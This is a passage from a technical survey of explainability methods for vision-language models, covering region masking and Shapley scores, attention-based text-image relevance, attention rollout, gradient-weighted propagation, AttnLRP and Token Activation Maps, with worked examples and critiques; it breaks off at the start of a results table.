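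Goldshmidt also compares three ways to hide an object. An exact mask follows the object's outline but can leave a recognisable silhouette. A rectangular box hides the shape but may cover parts of neighbouring objects. The third mask is a box with the neighbours' shapes cut out of it, so they stay visible.

For the test, GPT-4o received photographs with labelled objects, wrote a question about each and named the object needed to answer it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which PixelSHAP ranked that object first.

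| Model | Exact outline | Plain box | Box that spares neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6 | 58.1 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.3 | 43.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 49.8 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

The box that spares neighbours did best for all four models, though barely for LLaVA. On Llama, the plain box more often placed the right object among the top two (75.4% against 70.0%). Choosing the most central object was right 37.5% of the time. Goldshmidt reports an improvement over this baseline of 23 to 30 percentage points across models, but that range fits only GPT-4o and Gemini. The improvement was 12 points for LLaVA and 15 for Llama.

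The plain box changed the answers most in all four models, yet it was the worst at finding the right object in three of them. A large change in the output can therefore come from hiding too much. The test is also limited because the "right" object is the one GPT-4o considered necessary. If a model based its answer on something else in the picture, a score that faithfully reflected this would count as an error.

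### The choice of segments

Hiding parts of the input can score only the segments chosen beforehand, so if those segments are square patches, an object's effect is again split among several of them.

Cafagna and colleagues instead take regions from the model's own image encoder. The encoder's last layer represents each location in the picture as a list of numbers. A factorisation method finds a few patterns in these lists, and the locations where a pattern is strong form one region. An extra region covers the rest of the picture. In a picture of someone drinking, one region covered the glass, another the face and another the shirt.

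Between 8 and 12 regions were usually enough, which also reduces the computation needed. Eleven regions have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sets, so 2,048 runs give exact Shapley values. The same number of runs covers about 3% of the sets for 16 squares and a negligible fraction for 64 or 256. Smaller squares can show more detail, but with a fixed number of runs the scores become less reliable.

Cafagna and colleagues inspected 40 examples and found that using squares instead of the encoder's regions changed the explanation to some extent in about 10% of them. In one example, the model was asked where the picture was taken and answered "on a dirty road". With the encoder's regions, the road counted for the answer and the person and animals counted against it. The map made with squares partly contradicted this, even though the model and answer were the same.

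Fourteen AI researchers rated both kinds of map from 1 (best) to 5. The encoder's regions scored better on detail (2.18 against 2.46) and satisfaction (2.32 against 2.51), and about the same on completeness. Agreement between the raters was low, and the ratings measure plausibility, so they can't show which map was right about the road.

The encoder's regions aren't always meaningful to a person, and several followed the edges and corners of the picture. The method also worked poorly with encoders built on object detectors, whose boxes overlap heavily. Cafagna and colleagues suggest using a separate segmentation model in these cases. Its outlines are cleaner, but they no longer reflect how the explained model divides up the picture.

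### Optimising a blur

A method without fixed segments can hide an area of any shape. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) adapts an older method, iGOS++, to models that write free text.

They first decide which words to explain, because much of an answer follows from grammar or from the words before it. If the model has written "Leon" while naming the painter of a picture, the rest of "Leonardo da Vinci" is nearly certain even when the picture is blurred. For each token aₜ of the answer, Xing and colleagues compute

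LLRₜ = log P(aₜ | sharp image) − log P(aₜ | blurred image)

with the question and the preceding tokens the same in both terms. They keep the tokens for which this difference exceeds a threshold, apart from the first token. The score f to be explained is the sum of the kept tokens' log-probabilities.

The next step is to find a mask M with a value for every pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel sharp and 0 replaces it with its blurred version. An optimiser looks for the mask that minimises

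f(M) − f(1 − M) + penalties

The first term is low when blurring the chosen pixels destroys the answer. The second is high when keeping only those pixels sharp and blurring the rest of the picture restores the answer. The penalties keep the chosen area small and smooth. The optimiser uses gradients, so unlike PixelSHAP, this method requires access to the model's internals. It took 7.4 seconds per example on average.

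Blur is also meant to address a general objection to hiding parts of an image. Models learn from ordinary photographs, so when a black rectangle changes the output, the cause may be the missing information or the unusual picture. Xing and colleagues compared blurred, blank and noisy replacement images on three benchmarks using the insertion score, which is higher when the answer's probability recovers quickly as the most important pixels are restored. On MMVP, a set of questions about easily confused images, blur scored 0.811, noise 0.696 and a blank image 0.644. Blur also scored highest on the other two benchmarks. This supports blur as the better choice in practice, but the insertion test itself uses altered pictures, so it can't show that blurred pictures are natural enough.

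Xing and colleagues used their heatmaps to compare models. Changing the vision part of a model had a statistically significant effect on the highlighted regions (p = 0.0008), while changing the size of the language model did not (p = 0.121). For some correct answers, the highlighted regions seemed irrelevant to a human observer.

These comparisons leave out many examples in which the answer barely depends on the picture, because removing regions then changes the answer's probability too little to guide the optimiser. For 25.3% of the MMVP questions, blurring the whole image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30%. Xing and colleagues kept only the questions on which all the models clearly used the image, between 34% and 47% of each benchmark. Their findings therefore don't cover cases where the picture has little effect on the models' answers.

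### Searching for a sufficient set

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces EAGLE, which again uses fixed segments. Unlike Shapley methods, EAGLE searches for a small set of regions that is enough to produce a chosen word or sentence. It doesn't need gradients, but it needs the probabilities of the output tokens, not just the written answer.

EAGLE divides the picture into up to 64 irregular patches of similar pixels. For a set of patches S and one token, it computes

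F(S) = p(token | only S visible) + [1 − p(token | S hidden)]

and for several tokens it adds up their scores. The first part is high if S is sufficient for the token, and the second is high if the token can't do without S. Suppose the token is "donut" and S is the donut's patch. If the patch alone gives a probability of 0.8, and the rest of the picture gives 0.3, then F(S) = 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5.

Trying every set would again take an exponential number of runs, so EAGLE builds its set greedily. It tries each patch alone and keeps the best, then adds whichever remaining patch works best with it, and repeats this until it has ranked every patch. With 64 patches, EAGLE tests 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 candidate sets. It runs the model on each candidate once with the set visible and once with it hidden, for a total of about 4,160 runs.

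On captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EAGLE's insertion score was 0.701, compared with 0.560 for the method of Xing and colleagues. For single object words, EAGLE's highest-scoring point fell inside the correct object's box 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the other method. For whole captions, EAGLE used 18 GB of memory rather than 97 GB, but took 436 seconds per caption rather than 63. The insertion comparison favours EAGLE somewhat, because the first part of F closely matches what the insertion score measures. EAGLE's advantage was smaller when the models answered questions, where more of the text follows from language alone.

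EAGLE is also meant to show whether a word came from the picture or from language habits. It restores patches of the picture in order, records the word's probability at each step, and adds up how far each value is above the lowest one. A word whose probability hardly changes gets a low score, which Chen and colleagues interpret as reliance on language. In the printed formula, however, the lowest value comes from pictures with at least one patch visible. If the first patch alone makes "donut" nearly certain and the probability stays high, the word gets a low score even though it depends on the picture.

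### Hiding regions to correct mistakes

Chen and colleagues also apply EAGLE to wrong answers about whether an object is present. They search for the regions responsible and hide them to see if the answer changes. LLaVA-1.5's output included a snowboard that wasn't there, and the search traced the mistake to a surfboard. InternVL3.5 failed to detect a spoon partly covered by a fork, but detected it once the fork's head was hidden.

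The objection about unnatural pictures may apply to one of their examples. Qwen2.5-VL had overlooked a truck behind some sheep. When part of the picture was hidden, the model reported the truck but described it as partly covered by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo". The hidden region may have been misleading the model, or the black shape itself may have made a hidden vehicle seem more likely. Repeating the test with the region blurred instead would help to separate these explanations.

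Greedy search can initially overlook patches that are informative only together. Suppose two patches each show half of a bicycle, and neither is recognisable alone. Because the search compares single patches first, it may choose a piece of road and not test the two halves together early on. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* addresses this with TRACE, which fixes the number of regions in advance and samples whole sets of that size. TRACE keeps the best sets, makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round, and repeats.

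The same paper finds that no single region size is best. Small regions can break up a piece of evidence, while large ones mix it with background. The paper's other method, CoPAIR, begins with large groups of regions and pairs of groups. When CoPAIR was used as a starting point for greedy search on correctly classified images, it scored higher than TRACE on insertion for one version of CLIP (0.704 against 0.685) but lower for the image classifier ResNet-101 (0.839 against 0.848).

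Using TRACE as the starting point for greedy search on vision-language models changed insertion scores only slightly. TRACE had a larger advantage in correcting wrong yes-or-no answers with a single mask. Its masks corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL 3B (94.4%) and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-1.5 7B (96.0%). Trying masks of every size along the iGOS++ ranking corrected 72.6% and 70.3%, respectively.

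These rates are weaker evidence about the cause of the mistakes than they may seem. The search uses the fact that the answer is wrong, and there are only two possible answers, so it can pick, from many altered pictures, the one that most favours the other answer. Some of those pictures may change the answer through an odd effect of the mask, without removing what caused the mistake. It would be useful to compare these rates with how often the same search can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

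## How does attention relate text to frames, objects and grid cells?

Masking the donut shows how much the answer depends on it, but not whether the model connected it with the word "eating". In a model with cross-attention, the attention weights provide scores for such pairs with little computation. Xue and colleagues observe that most methods in the cross-modal relevance family display attention values. But the methods differ in which units they pair, and some of their best-known figures don't show text-image pairs.

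### X-Pool: one weight per frame

Text used to search for a video often describes only part of it, so a model that averages all the frames mixes in scenes the text doesn't mention. *X-Pool* (Gorti, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2022) therefore weights each frame by how well it matches the text. It takes 12 evenly spaced frames from each video and uses CLIP to turn the whole text and each frame into a vector.

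Learned matrices then convert the text vector into a *query* vector q, and each frame's vector into two new vectors, a *key* kᵢ and a *value* vᵢ. The key determines how much weight the frame gets, and the value is what the frame passes on:

aᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / [exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … + exp(aₙ)]

pooled vector = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here d is the number of entries in each vector (512) and n is the number of frames. The second line is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose three frames have the scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the pooled vector is 0.67v₁ + 0.24v₂ + 0.09v₃. X-Pool passes this vector through a few more layers, then ranks the videos by the cosine similarity between the result and the text vector.

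The explanation is a bar chart of the frames' weights, shown next to the frames. In one video, the middle frames had high weights for a text about a brain animation, while the last frame had a high weight for a text about a fictional character looking at a machine. For a text about a judge listening to competitors, the weights were spread over the whole clip.

Here the text enters the calculation as a single vector, so the table of cross-modal relevance has only one row and the bars can't show which word matched a frame. A frame with a high weight might show the judge, the competitors or both.

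The softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so the scores −8, −9 and −10 give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If someone compares a text about cooking with a video of a football match, the closest frame can still get a tall bar. An even spread over 12 frames, about 0.08 each, could mean that every frame fits the text or that none does. The bars can therefore rank frames within one video, but they aren't comparable between videos.

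The weights are useful for retrieval. On MSR-VTT, a collection of short captioned videos, X-Pool ranked the right video first for 46.9% of texts, compared with 43.1% for a CLIP-based model that averages the frames. As Gorti and colleagues inserted more unrelated clips into the test videos, the median rank of the right video worsened from 2 to 9 with X-Pool and from 2 to 46 with averaging. So the weights must, on the whole, suppress unrelated scenes, although this doesn't show that the bars for any particular video are right.

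The survey's other method for text and frames, HBI, measures the joint effects of words and frames, which a later section covers.

### Two ways to fill a table

If each word has its own vector, attention gives a table with a weight for every pair of word and image unit. How the weights are normalised depends on which side supplies the queries. With the question "what is she eating" and 256 visual tokens, each word's weights over the 256 tokens add up to one if the words are the queries. If the visual tokens are the queries, each token's weights over the four words add up to one.

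Whether words or visual tokens are the queries, some queries must give weight to something irrelevant. When words are the queries, "is" must spread its full weight over the picture, although nothing there corresponds to it. When visual tokens are the queries, a token showing a blank wall must divide its weight among the words. If it matches all four words equally badly, each gets 0.25, and a heatmap for "eating" has some colour on the wall. The same word and patch can therefore have very different scores depending on which is the query.

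### IAIS: comparing relations in the text with relations in the image

Most work on phrases and objects asks which phrase matches which region. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Relation Alignment for Calibrated Cross-modal Retrieval*, ask instead whether the phrases relate to one another in the caption as the objects do in the picture. They study UNITER, a model that joins the words and the detected regions into one sequence, in which every element can attend to every other. Its attention scores therefore form a square table with four blocks:

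| | To words | To regions |
|---|---|---|
| **From words** | Text to text | Text to image |
| **From regions** | Image to text | Image to image |

Ren and colleagues compare the text-to-text block with the image-to-image block. If a caption mentions "two surfers" and "the waves", the attention weight from the first phrase to the second should be similar to the weight from the surfer regions to the wave regions. This failed in one example, where the region for "a red shirt" gave considerable weight to a dog that the caption didn't mention.

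To measure the disagreement, they use Flickr30k Entities, a set of captioned photographs in which people have linked phrases to boxes. A phrase can have several words and an object several boxes. For each pair of objects, Ren and colleagues add up the weights going to all parts of the second object, then average over the parts of the first. This gives one small table for the caption and one for the picture, with the objects in the same order. The distance between a row a of the first table and the matching row b of the second is

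D(a, b) = Σⱼ aⱼ ln(aⱼ / bⱼ) + Σⱼ bⱼ ln(bⱼ / aⱼ)

Suppose the surfers' row is (0.6, 0.4) in the caption, meaning a weight of 0.6 on the surfers themselves and 0.4 on the waves. If the row for the picture is (0.9, 0.1), the distance is 0.54. If it is (0.7, 0.3), the distance is 0.04, and identical rows have a distance of zero. The measure, called ISDa, is the sum of these distances over all rows.

ISDa fell during UNITER's training while retrieval improved, with a correlation of −0.60. This is weak evidence that the two are connected, since any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated. A better test is to train a model to reduce the distance and see whether retrieval improves, which is the purpose of IAIS.

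Ordinary training data has no links between phrases and boxes, so IAIS uses the model's own attention between text and image to match them. It has two versions:

- The "singular" version pairs each region with the one word it scores highest. If the surfer's region pairs with "surfers" and the wave's region with "waves", the loss compares the weight between the two regions with the weight between the two words.
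- The "distributed" version goes through all the words. Suppose the surfer's region gives 0.8 of its weight to "surfers" and 0.2 to "waves". If "surfers" gives 0.1 to the wave's region and "waves" gives it 0.8, the route through the text has a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. The loss compares this with the direct weight from the surfer's region to the wave's region.

Both versions also make the same comparison starting from the words. Training multiplies the extra loss by a factor that rises from 0.007 at the beginning to 1 at the end, then adds it to the usual retrieval loss. The factor starts small because the model has to match words with regions before it can align their relations. IAIS uses attention from only the last of UNITER's 12 or 24 layers.

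With the smaller UNITER, ISDa fell from 0.26 after ordinary training to 0.18 with the singular version of IAIS and 0.17 with the distributed one. Retrieval improved slightly, as the model ranked a correct caption first for 85.5% of Flickr30k pictures after ordinary training and for 86.1% and 87.1% with the two versions.

The singular loss fell by a factor of about 450, from 0.59 to 0.0013, while ISDa, the distance it stands for, which relies on human annotations, fell by less than a third. A model can evidently come close to satisfying the loss without much better agreement between the caption and the picture. For example, if every region paired with the same word and spread its attention evenly over the picture, the image side of the singular loss would be zero, although nothing would be aligned. The published results don't show whether this happened. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that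 the alignment is coarse without object annotations.

Their figures show attention within the caption and within the picture, with and without IAIS. Neither kind of attention gives a score between text and image, even though Xue and colleagues list IAIS under phrase-and-object relevance. A reader can see that two objects have a similar relation in both modalities, but needs another source, such as the dataset's annotations, to link a phrase to its region.

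### SHAN and SLAN: matching words with objects

*Step-Wise Hierarchical Alignment Network for Image-Text Matching* (Ji, Chen and Wang, 2021) displays word-to-object weights. Its model, SHAN, compares a caption with 36 detected regions in three steps. In the first step, each word is a query and distributes its weight over the regions. For a picture of a child with an umbrella petting a yak, the figure shows suitable regions for "umbrella", "yak" and even "holding". In the second step, the query is one vector for the whole caption, so there is a single row of weights, as in X-Pool.

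SHAN's third step compares one vector for the whole picture with one for the whole caption, so it has no regions to display. The final similarity is the sum of the scores from all three steps, so the figures leave out part of it. In a version that aligns in only one direction, adding the third step raised the sum of six retrieval percentages from 510.5 to 513.8.

The contrast in SHAN's maps also depends on a scaling factor, set to 15, that multiplies the scores before the softmax. With this factor, a region whose score is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 4.5 times the weight, compared with 1.1 times without it. A sharply focused map can thus come from small differences in the scores.

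SHAN takes its boxes from a detector that doesn't use the caption, whereas *SLAN* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the text to move the boxes. SLAN keeps up to ten promising regions, then adjusts them in three rounds. In each round it divides the area around a box into cells, finds each cell's highest similarity to any word, and uses these similarities to shift the box's centre. It also rescales the box by learned factors. When Zhai and colleagues changed "a man in a red coat" to "a man in black pants", the regions moved accordingly. The figures colour three words in each caption and mark the regions with the highest matching scores in the same colours.

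SLAN learns this from 14 million image-text pairs, without any labels linking words to regions. Its target for each box is the average of the positions the model itself proposed in the three rounds, so it has to learn which words match which regions from the image-text pairs. On the Flickr30k grounding test, the largest version of SLAN ranked the correct region first for 90.6% of phrases, compared with 87.7% for GLIPv2, whose training data included 3 million region-word labels. This is good evidence that SLAN's boxes are plausible, meaning that they agree well with human ones. The test doesn't measure whether a retrieval score depends on the marked box, but hiding the box would help to find out.

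### CRRN, MMT and t-RNetAttn: matching words with grid cells

*Cross-modal Relational Reasoning Network for Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Liu and Peng, 2021) uses human labels to train attention directly. The network, CRRN, is trained on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, with annotations that link some words to boxes in the photographs. Grid cells are the queries and words are the keys. A cell counts as a match for a word if it overlaps the word's box at all.

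Two extra losses use these matches. One penalises the network if its largest attention weight on a matching pair is below a threshold. The other penalises it if too little weight falls on matching cells when it averages the grid cells before answering.

CRRN's figures highlight the words and image regions that get high attention, and show the same for a baseline without the extra losses. In one example, the question is which company a hat is from. The baseline highlights the hat but also a woman's chest and thighs, and answers "nike". CRRN highlights only the hat and correctly answers "adidas".

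The second loss raised accuracy from 59.34% to 60.33% when it required 80% of the attention weight to fall on matching cells, but only to 60.07% when it required 100%. Chen and colleagues suggest that some unlabeled regions are still relevant to the question. If so, a map that highlights exactly what the annotators marked may come from a model that doesn't use all the useful evidence.

MMT, which Xue and colleagues built to write endings for illustrated stories, computes attention weights from each word to every image region and from each region to every word, and displays both sets as heatmaps.

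Yang, Lan and Narasimhan (2020), in *Robust and Interpretable Grounding of Spatial References with Relation Networks*, work mainly with simple maps, in which each cell is empty or contains an object such as a rock. An instruction names a goal, for instance the rock one cell below a spade. Their model, t-RNetAttn, considers pairs of neighbouring cells. For each pair it computes attention weights over the words of the instruction, and the weighted average of the word vectors supplies the parameters of a small network that scores the pair. The figures show three quantities:

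- The attention weights give the importance of each word for a particular pair of cells. In a map with two rocks, "rock" and "spade" both got high weights only for the rock that was below a spade.
- The relation map gives each cell the highest score among its pairs. The figures show absolute values, so a reader can't tell strongly positive scores from strongly negative ones.
- The value map gives the predicted value of each location for reaching the goal. This is the model's output, so it needs an explanation and doesn't provide one.

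Only the attention weights relate text to the map, and they relate a word to two cells jointly. The relation map has one number per cell, so it is closer to a list of contributions.

### Reading weights from a model and training them

X-Pool and SHAN learn their attention weights only to match text with videos or images, and nothing in their training rewards weights that look right to a person. Anyone with suitable annotations can compute ISDa for a trained model that attends within both modalities, without changing the model. Training with the IAIS or CRRN losses, by contrast, produces a different model with clearer alignments, so those alignments can't explain why the original model gave a certain answer.

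Training attention also makes the maps harder to use as evidence. CRRN's losses reward weight on the regions that people marked, so a bright patch on the hat partly shows that the losses worked. The loss for word-cell pairs uses only the largest weight in the last attention layer, so the network could meet the threshold with one good match while getting most of its information by other routes. Accuracy rose from 59.34% to 60.58% with both losses, so the supervised attention probably has some effect on the answers. But that gain is an average over many questions, and the attention in a particular figure may still have had little effect on the answer.

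### Is attention an explanation?

X-Pool's weights can be misleading because the frame with the highest weight may have no effect on the output. If the three frames have weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the first frame's value vector is zero, the pooled vector is 0.24v₂ + 0.09v₃. Removing the first frame raises the other weights to 0.73 and 0.27, so the pooled vector becomes 0.73v₂ + 0.27v₃. This is about three times as long but points in the same direction. X-Pool then rescales the vector to a standard size, so the similarity to the text doesn't change.

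This is an extreme case. Gorti and colleagues begin training with identical keys and values, so the two would have to become very different during training before a frame could match the text so well and contribute nothing. How often attention weights are misleading in practice is an empirical question, which researchers first debated for text-only models.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. The attention weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words. They then kept the rest of each network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that gave nearly the same output, which they often found. They argued that if attention to "terrible" and attention to "the" lead to the same prediction,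 a heatmap highlighting "terrible" can't be presented as the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network computes its attention weights together with everything else, so weights inserted from outside don't show what a trained network would do. They also pointed out that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. On some of the datasets, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so attention hardly mattered there and changing it proves little.

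For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to give the original predictions with attention as different as possible. How different the attention could become depended on the dataset. They then inserted both sets of attention weights into a simpler model that processes each word separately. The original weights led to better predictions than the deliberately different ones, so they contained information about which words matter. Attention can explain a prediction if the explanation only has to be one reasonable account, but Jain and Wallace's alternatives remain a problem for anyone who needs the single true account.

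The IAIS results are loosely comparable for images. Adding IAIS to the smaller UNITER measurably changes its attention, but its retrieval scores on Flickr30k change by less than two percentage points. These scores are averages, so the two versions may still disagree on individual images.

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that generative models such as LLaVA consistently give high attention weights to certain visual tokens that are unrelated to the text. Removing these tokens, which the paper calls visual attention sinks, didn't hurt performance, so the problem in the three-frame example also occurs in real models. In the sketch-retrieval results of Lin and colleagues, described earlier, patches with *low* attention were mostly dispensable. A low weight may therefore be better evidence that a patch doesn't matter than a high weight is that it does.

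*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) found that generative models tend to attend to the relevant part of a picture even when they answer incorrectly, especially when the detail in question is small. Enlarging that part and giving it to the model again improved accuracy. In such cases the attention map correctly shows where the model attended, but the model failed to make out what was there.

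## How is relevance traced through a model with many layers?

In a transformer, the vector at each word or image patch position soon contains information from elsewhere in the input. A high attention weight on "eating" in layer 20 therefore applies to all the information held at that position by then, which may be mostly about the donut.

The same mixing happens in generative models. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that image information first moves into the positions of the question's words. In the higher layers, the combined information moves to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that most of the transfer from image to instruction happens in the shallow layers, so a map of late-layer attention to the image patches would miss it.

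Tracing methods combine all the layers to trace an output back to the original words and patches. The scores from many of these methods are called "relevance", but a score traced from an output to a single input token measures that token's contribution to the output, not the relevance of a text-image pair.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the attention tables of successive layers. A transformer layer adds the result of attention to the vector already at each position, through what is known as a residual connection. Rollout allows for this by replacing a layer's attention table W with

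A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, so half of each position's content comes from attention and half stays where it was. For L layers, the rollout is the product A_L × … × A₂ × A₁. Each entry adds up all the routes from an input token to a position in the last layer, multiplying the weights along each route.

Suppose "eating" gives 0.8 of its attention to the donut patch in layer 1 and 0.2 to itself, while all other positions attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the answer position gives all its attention to "eating". After the adjustment for residual connections, "eating" takes 0.4 of its content from the patch, and the answer position takes 0.5 of its content from "eating". The patch's rollout score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, although the answer position does not attend to the patch in layer 2.

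Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text-only transformer with six layers, which predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". They hid one word at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage was much smaller for a pretrained model that judged the sentiment of sentences, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

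Rollout does not account for the size and direction of the vectors that attention passes on, or for the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately between attention steps. Its scores are all positive, and they are the same whether the answer is "donut" or "cake". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

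In generative models, each position can attend only to earlier ones, so tokens near the start receive attention from all later tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour those early tokens without a correction.

### Two input types and one chosen answer

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, extended the idea to models with cross-attention and made the scores depend on the chosen answer. An attention layer usually has several heads, each with its own table of weights A. Chefer and colleagues multiply every weight by its gradient ∇A, the rate at which the answer's score changes with that weight. They set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

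Ā = average over heads of max(0, ∇A × A)

The method keeps four tables. R_tt relates words to words, R_ii patches to patches, R_ti words (rows) to patches (columns), and R_it patches to words. R_tt and R_ii start as identity matrices, because each token at first contains only itself. R_ti and R_it start at zero. The method then goes through the layers in order and updates the tables. For self-attention among the words, the rules are

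R_tt ← R_tt + Ā R_tt
R_ti ← R_ti + Ā R_ti

For cross-attention from words to patches, they are

R_ti ← R_ti + (R̄_tt)ᵀ Ā R̄_ii
R_tt ← R_tt + Ā R_it

The superscript T swaps rows and columns. The bars mark a rescaling that subtracts the identity matrix, scales each row to sum to one, and adds the identity back. This gives equal weight to a token's own content and to what it has taken from other tokens. In the first cross-attention rule, R̄_ii passes a patch's score to the patches that had already fed into it, and (R̄_tt)ᵀ does the same for words. The image-side rules are the same, with words and patches exchanged.

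For example, an input might contain the words "she" and "eating", a patch showing the woman's head and a patch showing the donut. If the model begins with cross-attention, R̄_tt and R̄_ii are still identity matrices, so R_ti becomes Ā. "She" has attention weights of 0.6 for the head and 0.4 for the donut, with gradients of 0.5 and 0.25, so its row is (0.30, 0.10). "Eating" has weights of 0.3 and 0.7, with gradients of −0.5 and 1. The negative product is set to zero, so its row is (0, 0.70).

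Self-attention among the words comes next. Suppose its Ā has the row (0.2, 0.4) for "she", meaning 0.2 to itself and 0.4 to "eating", and the row (0.1, 0.3) for "eating". The new score for "she" and the donut is

0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.40

| R_ti | Head, before | Donut, before | Head, after | Donut, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| "eating" | 0 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

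"She" now has a higher score with the donut than with the head, although its own cross-attention gave more weight to the head. This is because the position has taken in information from "eating", including that word's link to the donut. The higher score in a finished table is therefore not evidence that the model mistook the woman for a donut.

Many such models add a classification token to the text and predict the answer from its final vector. To explain an answer, Chefer and colleagues use only this token's row in these tables. Its row in R_tt scores the words and its row in R_ti scores the patches, which gives a list of contributions for each modality. The other rows of R_ti relate the question's words to patches, which is the form of cross-modal relevance in the survey by Xue and colleagues. But the gradients come from one answer, so these rows would differ between "donut" and "cake".

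Chefer and colleagues tested LXMERT on 10,000 visual questions, removing the image tokens with the lowest scores first. The model kept most of its accuracy even with more than 80% of the image tokens removed. For words, their method did about as well as a more complicated one from the same group, so the cross-attention rules mainly helped on the image side. Chefer and colleagues also turned the scores into object outlines for DETR, an object detector. Average precision was 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the next-best method and 0.1 for rollout. The test was lenient, since an overlap of 0.2 counted as a match and the results leave out small objects.

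### AttnLRP: sharing out the output score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, works backwards from the output. It takes the score of the chosen answer, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and divides it among the numbers that produced it. It then divides each share again, one operation at a time, until it reaches the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the shares in every layer should add up to the same output score.

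For a weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, each input receives relevance in proportion to its term:

Rᵢ = (wᵢxᵢ / z) × R

If z = 2 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = 4 and its relevance is 4, the two inputs get relevances of 6 and −2. Chefer and colleagues' method would discard the negative share, which is evidence against the answer.

Attention is harder to divide up, because it multiplies two sets of computed numbers and contains a softmax. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, provide rules for both. The output of attention is a sum of products, each an attention weight times an entry of a value vector. AttnLRP divides the relevance among the products and then splits each product's share equally between its two factors. For a softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the rule is

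Rᵢ(input) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

The relevance shares assigned to a softmax's inputs may not add up to the relevance the softmax received. When all N inputs are zero, the softmax still gives each a weight of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. AttnLRP assigns the remainder to a bias term, which doesn't pass it on.

Rollout traces information through the attention weights but takes the weights as given. AttnLRP also assigns relevance to the weights, and passes it back to the queries and keys that determined them. A word can therefore receive relevance for directing attention to the donut, even if the model passes on little of the word's own content.

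*Revisiting LRP* points out that these methods ignore positional encoding, the information about where each token stands in the sequence, so some relevance is lost and the total is no longer conserved. AttnLRP takes only about as long as one backward pass, but it needs a lot of memory. In the comparison in *Tracing the Evidence*, it used 87 GB for a sequence of around 3,000 tokens, while VTRACE used 31 GB.

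### Token Activation Map (TAM)

In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed that the maps for related words in a generated text tend to look alike. When a caption mentioned a plate and then a fork, an ordinary map for "fork" also highlighted the plate. Their method, TAM, removes the part of a word's map that earlier text can account for.

TAM first computes a raw map. The model's output layer has a weight vector for every token in its vocabulary, and multiplying that vector by the final vector at a position gives the token's score there. A model normally uses only the scores at the last position, to choose the next word. TAM computes the token's score at every image position and sets negative scores to zero, so the raw map for "fork" shows where the image vectors give that word a positive score.

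The next step is to estimate the interference E, a weighted average of the maps for all earlier tokens, in both the prompt and the answer. An earlier token gets a large weight if the vector at its position also favours "fork". Earlier occurrences of "fork" itself get no weight, since otherwise a repeated word would erase its own map. TAM then subtracts sE from the raw map A. It chooses the scale s that makes the squared difference between A and sE as small as possible, which gives

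s = Σ AᵢEᵢ / Σ Eᵢ²

Suppose three patches show a fork, a plate and the table. The raw map for "fork" is (0.9, 0.6, 0.1), and the interference is (0.2, 0.8, 0.1). Then s = 0.67 / 0.69 ≈ 0.97, and subtracting s times the interference from the raw map leaves about (0.71, −0.18, 0.00). TAM sets the negative value to zero, so only the fork remains. A filter then replaces each value with a weighted average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, giving the most weight to values near the median. This removes isolated bright spots.

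Li and colleagues compared the maps with hand-drawn object outlines on captioned photographs, using Qwen2-VL 2B. In the table, "object words" is the overlap between the highlighted area and the outline, and "function words" is the share of the image left unhighlighted for words such as "is" and "the". The combined score is low if either is low.

| Method | Object words (%) | Function words (%) | Combined (%) |
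|---|---|---|---|
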